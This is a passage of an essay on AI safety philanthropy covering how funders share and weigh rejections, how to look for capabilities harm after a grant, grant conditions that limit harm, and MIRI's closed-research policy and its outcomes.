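Another commenter was uncomfortable with funders telling each other things they wouldn't tell the applicant. Linch said the fund mostly didn't give detailed reasons. He had once written fairly elaborate feedback for an applicant, but others dissuaded him from sending it, and he thought they were probably right. He would have liked to explain more if the fund had about three times the staff. Chen preferred a channel where only grantmakers could post but anyone could read, and said he would be happy to share about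 97% of his thoughts there.

The newer systems give applicants only some of this protection. The Survival and Flourishing Fund may show an application to other funders who might pay for the work, but it promises not to share its evaluations further without the applicant's permission. Its evaluators can still share their own notes if they respect applicants' privacy. On Lightcone Commons, evaluators choose who sees their comments, and the widest setting includes everyone on the platform except the applicants. New evaluators in later rounds will be able to read these widely visible comments. This protects well against adverse selection, but evaluators could keep seeing a mistaken criticism in round after round without the applicant knowing it exists.

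### How much a rejection should count

Linch worried that published rejections would lead each funder to copy the one before. Dawn Drescher, who co-founded a market for AI safety grants, had heard of funders reasoning that a project in the Long-Term Future Fund's area must have something wrong with it if that fund hadn't supported it. If the fund had turned the project down because it couldn't find an expert to evaluate it, a second funder might decline after hearing about that rejection, and a third after hearing about both, without anyone having examined the project. Drescher thought it would help the applicant if the first funder had publicly given its reason.

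Correcting for overestimated benefits gives very different results in these cases. Suppose the average application does no good, and true values and evaluators' errors both have a standard deviation of 1. An evaluator whose estimate is +1 should then expect a true value of +0.5. If she learns that another funder independently put the project below zero, her expectation falls to about +0.06. A second independent rejection lowers it to about −0.2. But if the second funder only copied the first, her expectation should stay at +0.06, and if the first never assessed the project, it should stay at +0.5.

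Michael Dickens, commenting on Linch's account in 2023, suggested that funders should defer more in a field where more people investigate for themselves. His impression was that startup investors mostly follow each other, while AI safety funders might still check enough for themselves to be worth following. As more donors give through a few shared evaluators, each additional opinion will probably add less information.

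A reasonable rule of thumb is to ask why the other funder declined, and to try harder to find out when the possible harm is greater. Suppose another fund has turned down the two researchers who want $140,000 for their tests of AI agents. If the fund had run out of money or doesn't fund benchmarks, the evaluator can ignore the rejection. If it expected the tests to be mediocre, she should read the pair's earlier work and lower her estimate somewhat, but she can still back them if she disagrees.

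If the other fund rejected the proposal because it thought a frontier company would train on the tests, the grantmaker shouldn't fund it until she can say what that fund got wrong or what the researchers have since changed. For instance, they may have agreed to keep the scoring code private. If the other fund won't explain its rejection, a day or two of asking is enough for a harmless project. If the work can't be taken back after publication, she should give the proposal to a competent person who hasn't heard about the rejection, and fund it only if that person would too.

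## Looking for harm after the grant is made

Suppose the evaluator funds the two researchers, and a year later they send her a final report listing the tests they built, the government institutes that asked for them and the assistant they hired. The report doesn't mention that an AI company runs the tests every night on its half-trained models, because the company never told them. If she judges the grant by the report, she will call it a success no matter how the company used the tests.

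### Why benefits show and harms don't

Grantees look hard for good results, since their next grant may depend on them. Good results are also easy to find, because papers name their authors and new hires have known employers. But nobody tells a funder that its grant sped up capabilities research. An engineer at an AI company who gets a useful idea from a safety paper has no reason to tell the paper's funder, and her contract may forbid it.

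Most acceleration is also too small to see. In the earlier example, the method for monitoring a model's reasoning brought AI forward by about two days. METR's time horizons have doubled every four to seven months, so two days of progress would lengthen a 50-minute horizon by about half a minute. No graph of AI progress could show a change that small, yet the estimated harm was about as large as the grant's corrected benefit.

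Harm can take years to appear, and by then many other things have contributed to it. Christiano began working on human feedback at OpenAI in 2017, and ChatGPT came out five years later. A typical grant would have ended long before then, and the evaluator might have changed jobs. People have examined Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI more closely than almost any other, and they still disagree about its effect.

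Other safety researchers are the people most likely to notice harm, but many of them depend on the same few funders. A researcher who says that a colleague's grant sped up AI capabilities is also criticising the funder that will read her next application.

Outside reviewers have mostly measured benefits too. One donor published a long yearly review of AI safety organisations from 2016 to 2021, comparing each organisation's output with its budget. He later said the work had become somewhat painful and that he had never known how many people it helped.

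### The opposite mistake

A good project that a funder refuses for fear of harm leaves no trace either. A scandal does, so funders get a lopsided education from their own decisions:

| What happened | What the funder usually sees | What it is likely to learn |
|---|---|---|
| It funded good work | Papers and hires | Fund more of this |
| It funded work that sped up AI slightly | Papers and hires | Fund more of this |
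| It funded someone who caused a scandal | News stories | Avoid anyone similar |
| It refused a good project | Nothing | Nothing |
| It refused a harmful project | Nothing | Nothing |

A funder that learns only from the harms it sees will become too cautious about those and overlook more diffuse ones. It may reject an eccentric but careful applicant because of one bad headline, yet renew a respectable laboratory's grant even though every AI company uses that laboratory's methods.

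Some people think the field has also become too afraid of acceleration. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, a forum post, argues that almost anything can be construed as speeding up AI, and that this fear is paralysing people who could be reducing the risk. It attributes the fear partly to loss aversion, since people fear making things worse more than they value making them better. This explanation fits some researchers well, because they may feel responsible for a dangerous idea they publish. It fits funders less well, because they can approve the same work and never hear about the consequences.

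Funders can partly correct this by checking, as Linch once did, how a project that worried them turned out after someone else funded it. They still won't learn how the rejected projects that never started would have turned out, and those may include the best ones.

### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer can find out who uses the work by reading the papers that cite it, starting with those by AI developers, and checking what they did with the result. Counting citations doesn't help much, because researchers cite many papers out of courtesy. Reading the citing papers would have worked for induction heads, since the architecture papers that built on this interpretability finding named it.

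Citations miss a lot, however. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field that publishes much of its work outside journals, partly because people who expect advanced AI within a couple of years don't want to spend time writing papers, so the reviewer has to search forum posts and code repositories too. Companies also keep their most useful methods to themselves. Tan (2026), in *Writing*, suggests that they probably have alignment findings they can never publish, because doing so would reveal too much about how they train their models. If so, developers' papers leave out the uses that matter most here, and a lack of citations from them is only weak evidence that a grant did no harm.

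The reviewer can also ask where everyone the grant paid works now, and on which team. She should ask when they decided to move, because someone who had accepted a company's offer before the grant began would have joined the company anyway.

Promises about publication are the easiest to check. Preprint servers and code repositories record posting dates, which a grantmaker can compare with the grant agreement in an afternoon.

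Finally, the fund can pay a critic to argue that the grant did harm. The critic should get the same fee whatever she finds, and preferably shouldn't need the fund's money for her own work. A hired critic will always find something, so the fund should ask her how likely she really thinks the harm is and let the grantee reply. A forum post, *Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles*, suggests prizes for people whose early criticism was ignored and later proved right. Prizes would reward critics whom no funder thought to hire, but only years after the criticism had made them unpopular.

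### Reviewing one interpretability grant

Imagine that in 2024 a fund gave three researchers $300,000 for a tool that finds which internal features of a language model lead it to deceive users. They promised to show a named outsider any result that could improve training before publishing it. Late in 2026 the fund pays a reviewer for two weeks' work. She finds the following:

| Check | Finding | Evidence that would change the verdict |
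|---|---|---|
| Use by others | 60 papers cite the tool: 48 in passing, nine to study deception and three to choose training data | A developer's paper that credits the tool with cheaper training, or one that describes catching a deceptive model with it |
| Staff | One is at a university, one on a frontier company's safety team and one on a company's training team | Proof that the third had the job offer before the grant |
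| Publication promise | The team posted code for choosing training data three weeks before the outsider replied | An email in which the outsider had already agreed |
| Independent discovery | Another group posted a similar tool five months later | Signs that this group had seen an early draft |
| The critic's case | One of the three papers on training data saved 1% of computing power on a small model | A test on a large model in which the saving disappears or grows |

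If the second group worked independently, the grant brought the 1% saving forward by only five months. The expected acceleration, calculated as for the monitoring grant, then falls from two days to about four hours, not counting any further acceleration from better AI speeding up research.

The reviewer would probably conclude that the grant did a little good and possibly a little harm. Nine papers used the tool for its intended purpose, but nobody has yet caught a deceptive model with it. A developer's paper reporting a large saving on its main model would reverse that conclusion. The broken promise probably did little damage, since it made only three weeks' difference, but it is the clearest finding and the best reason not to renew the grant on the same terms.

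Independent discovery is informative only when it happens. If no second group had found the idea, it might have been hard to find, or others might have stopped looking once they could download the first group's work.

A clean review should reassure the fund only slightly. Suppose 10% of such grants do harm, and a review finds signs of it in 30% of the harmful ones and, by mistake, in 5% of the harmless ones (all invented figures). After a review that finds nothing, the chance that the grant did harm is:

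(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 7.6%

The fund learns very little when a review finds no problems, because most harmful grants would also pass. If the review does find something, the chance that the grant is harmful rises to 40%, which justifies a much closer look but not an accusation.

Two weeks of a reviewer's time costs about $7,700 at a salary of $200,000 a year. That is under 3% of this grant but nearly a fifth of the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant of about $43,000. A fund that makes small grants could limit its reviews to all grants that produced a new training method and a random sample of the rest. The fund needs the random sample to find out whether it missed harm from grants that hadn't worried it.

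### Conditions that limit harm or reveal it

A funder can make the reviewer's job easier by setting the terms of review in the grant agreement. The interpretability team, for example, promised a review before publication as a condition of its grant. The agreement should name the reviewer, give her a deadline (two weeks, say) and state what happens if she misses it. Without a deadline, a busy reviewer can block a paper by not reading it. She should be able to ask the authors to hold back a method, but not an unflattering result.

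Paying in stages gives the funder some influence after the work starts. The funder might pay 60% at first and the rest after a report halfway through. Grantees will write favorable reports if the second payment depends on good news, so it is better to make it depend on full answers to fixed questions, such as which companies have asked for the tool and what they wanted it for. Staged payment also makes hiring harder, since a small team can't safely offer somebody a two-year job with one year's money.

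Limits on how a grantee spends a grant can fail because the grantee can move its own money. Suppose an organisation has $2 million of its own and plans to spend $500,000 on safety tests and the rest on training methods. A funder gives it another $500,000 that it may spend only on the tests. The organisation can pay for the tests with the grant and move its own $500,000 to training methods without breaking any rule. The limit has an effect only if the organisation wouldn't otherwise have paid for the tests, or if the agreement also covers how it spends its own money.

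Grantees who disclose company money should also disclose free computing power, paid consulting and job offers under discussion. They have to keep disclosing after the grant starts, because a company may become interested only once the work succeeds. They also have to disclose before signing any confidentiality agreement. Epoch could no longer freely name its sponsor after it signed its FrontierMath contract.

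### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute voluntarily went much further than any of these conditions require. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) announced in November that most of the institute's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them, usually because publication would bring a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction yet to worries about publishing AI research.

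MIRI was trying to find new foundations for AI that people could understand and control, as an alternative to the usual way of training neural networks. Soares thought nobody could tell in advance whether such ideas would help capabilities researchers. They might be like interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation but doesn't make any calculation faster, so publishing them would be safe. Or they might be like probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a picture by itself but was central to discovering the machine learning that can. It could take years to find out which.

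He also argued that secrecy would help the researchers think. Some had noticed that they avoided whole areas because an idea there might be dangerous to publish. They reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and at retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would get out. Under the new policy they could have the idea first and worry about publication later. This is a good argument for reviewing work before publication, but such review doesn't require keeping most of the work secret.

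Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get scientific feedback and raise money. Outside researchers would lose useful ideas, and keeping secrets would take time and strain relationships. He still thought the policy would speed up MIRI's research overall.

According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017), the funder gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years after an outstanding machine-learning researcher praised its published work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Most of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers remained sceptical. The only possible harm mentioned in its published reasons is that a large grant might look like too strong an endorsement. Open Philanthropy recommended another $10.4 million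 in 2019 and 2020, when outsiders could no longer read most of MIRI's new work. It may have had private access to that work, but other donors couldn't check it.

One of those donors had pointed out in 2019 that an organisation might publish nothing because it had dangerous results, because it had no results, or because its staff enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart. MIRI's defenders replied that few outsiders had checked its work even when it published openly, and that it had once spent almost six months deciding whether to release logical induction, so its caution wasn't invented to hide a lack of results.

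In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the secret research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", and that he didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. MIRI had spent about $17 million from 2018 to 2020, though not all of it on this research. MIRI deserves credit for disclosing the failure, since nobody outside could have shown it. But because the work was secret, other researchers couldn't study it to learn which of the three explanations was right.

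Thomas Kwa, who joined a later MIRI project in 2022, described similar costs in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). His team understood that it couldn't pass on Soares's ideas without approval. Team members couldn't easily tell which of their own ideas came from his, so they mostly shared nothing. When they finally talked to an outside researcher, he found enough problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier had he known of them. Soares later said that the team was supposed to follow its leader's judgement about confidentiality, not his, and that perhaps not everyone had understood this. If so, the misunderstanding may have restricted them as much as a stricter rule would have.

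One team member later estimated the danger they had been guarding against. He gave a 15% chance that Soares's way of thinking was useful for building AI and, if so, a 15% to 50% chance that it would spread to AI companies, depending on how freely the team talked. The chance of both is about 2% to 8%. He had earlier put the first figure at 45%, which made the combined chance three times as high, and he admitted that nobody can easily tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance in such cases.

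Kwa thought the team should have worked openly until it had impressive results and then become more secretive. It would have received the criticism much sooner that way. The risk is that a team publishes an important idea before anyone recognises its importance, as might have happened with something like probability theory. Kwa considered a sudden breakthrough unlikely, and for an inexperienced team he was surely right.

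MIRI had stopped explaining itself, but it now mainly tries to explain the danger of AI to everyone. Bourgon (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, put policy and communication above research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gave two reasons: less hope of solving alignment in time, and more hope of an international agreement to halt frontier AI development.

Doubts about MIRI's past work still affect its fundraising. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, someone asked for a list of recent outputs and budgets. For projects too dangerous to describe, the commenter suggested giving at least the hours spent, the general type of work and whether it was still going on. An employee, speaking personally, replied that fear of acceleration wasn't why MIRI didn't publish such lists, and that it wanted donors who would back varied experiments without a full justification of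 each. He said one ambitious research push, which he dated to 2020 and 2021, had produced essentially nothing but had been the right bet. Any funder of secret research could usefully ask for the three details the commenter suggested, because they reveal almost nothing about the ideas but would still expose a project that had quietly stopped.

Nobody can say whether MIRI's secrecy policy prevented any harm. If the secret research contained nothing useful, MIRI accepted the drawbacks of secrecy for no benefit. If it contained an idea that would have made AI more capable, the policy may have been worth those drawbacks. Outsiders would see the same thing in either case.

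### What funders have admitted

No AI safety funder appears to have published a finding that one of its own grants did more harm than good. The nearest examples are the Nya Dagbladet grant, which the Future of Life Institute never paid; Tallinn's doubts about Anthropic, which concern an investment rather than a grant; and the OpenAI grant, which Karnofsky defended.

At least one grant has probably done harm. In the more optimistic of Austin Chen's two invented portfolios, 4% of projects are harmful. At that rate, about 33 of the Long-Term Future Fund's 820 or more grants would have done harm, although not all of the fund's grants were for AI safety. The true rate could be much lower, but a funder that has never looked for harm can't use the lack of known cases as evidence that it is.

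Funders also have understandable reasons not to publish findings of harm. A public finding could ruin a grantee who did exactly what he promised, and the first funder to publish one would look worse than those that had never checked. Several funders could avoid both problems by pooling their reviews and publishing only the types of work involved and totals, such as "of 60 grants reviewed, three probably did harm". They should also publish how many reviews reached no conclusion, which would probably be most of them.
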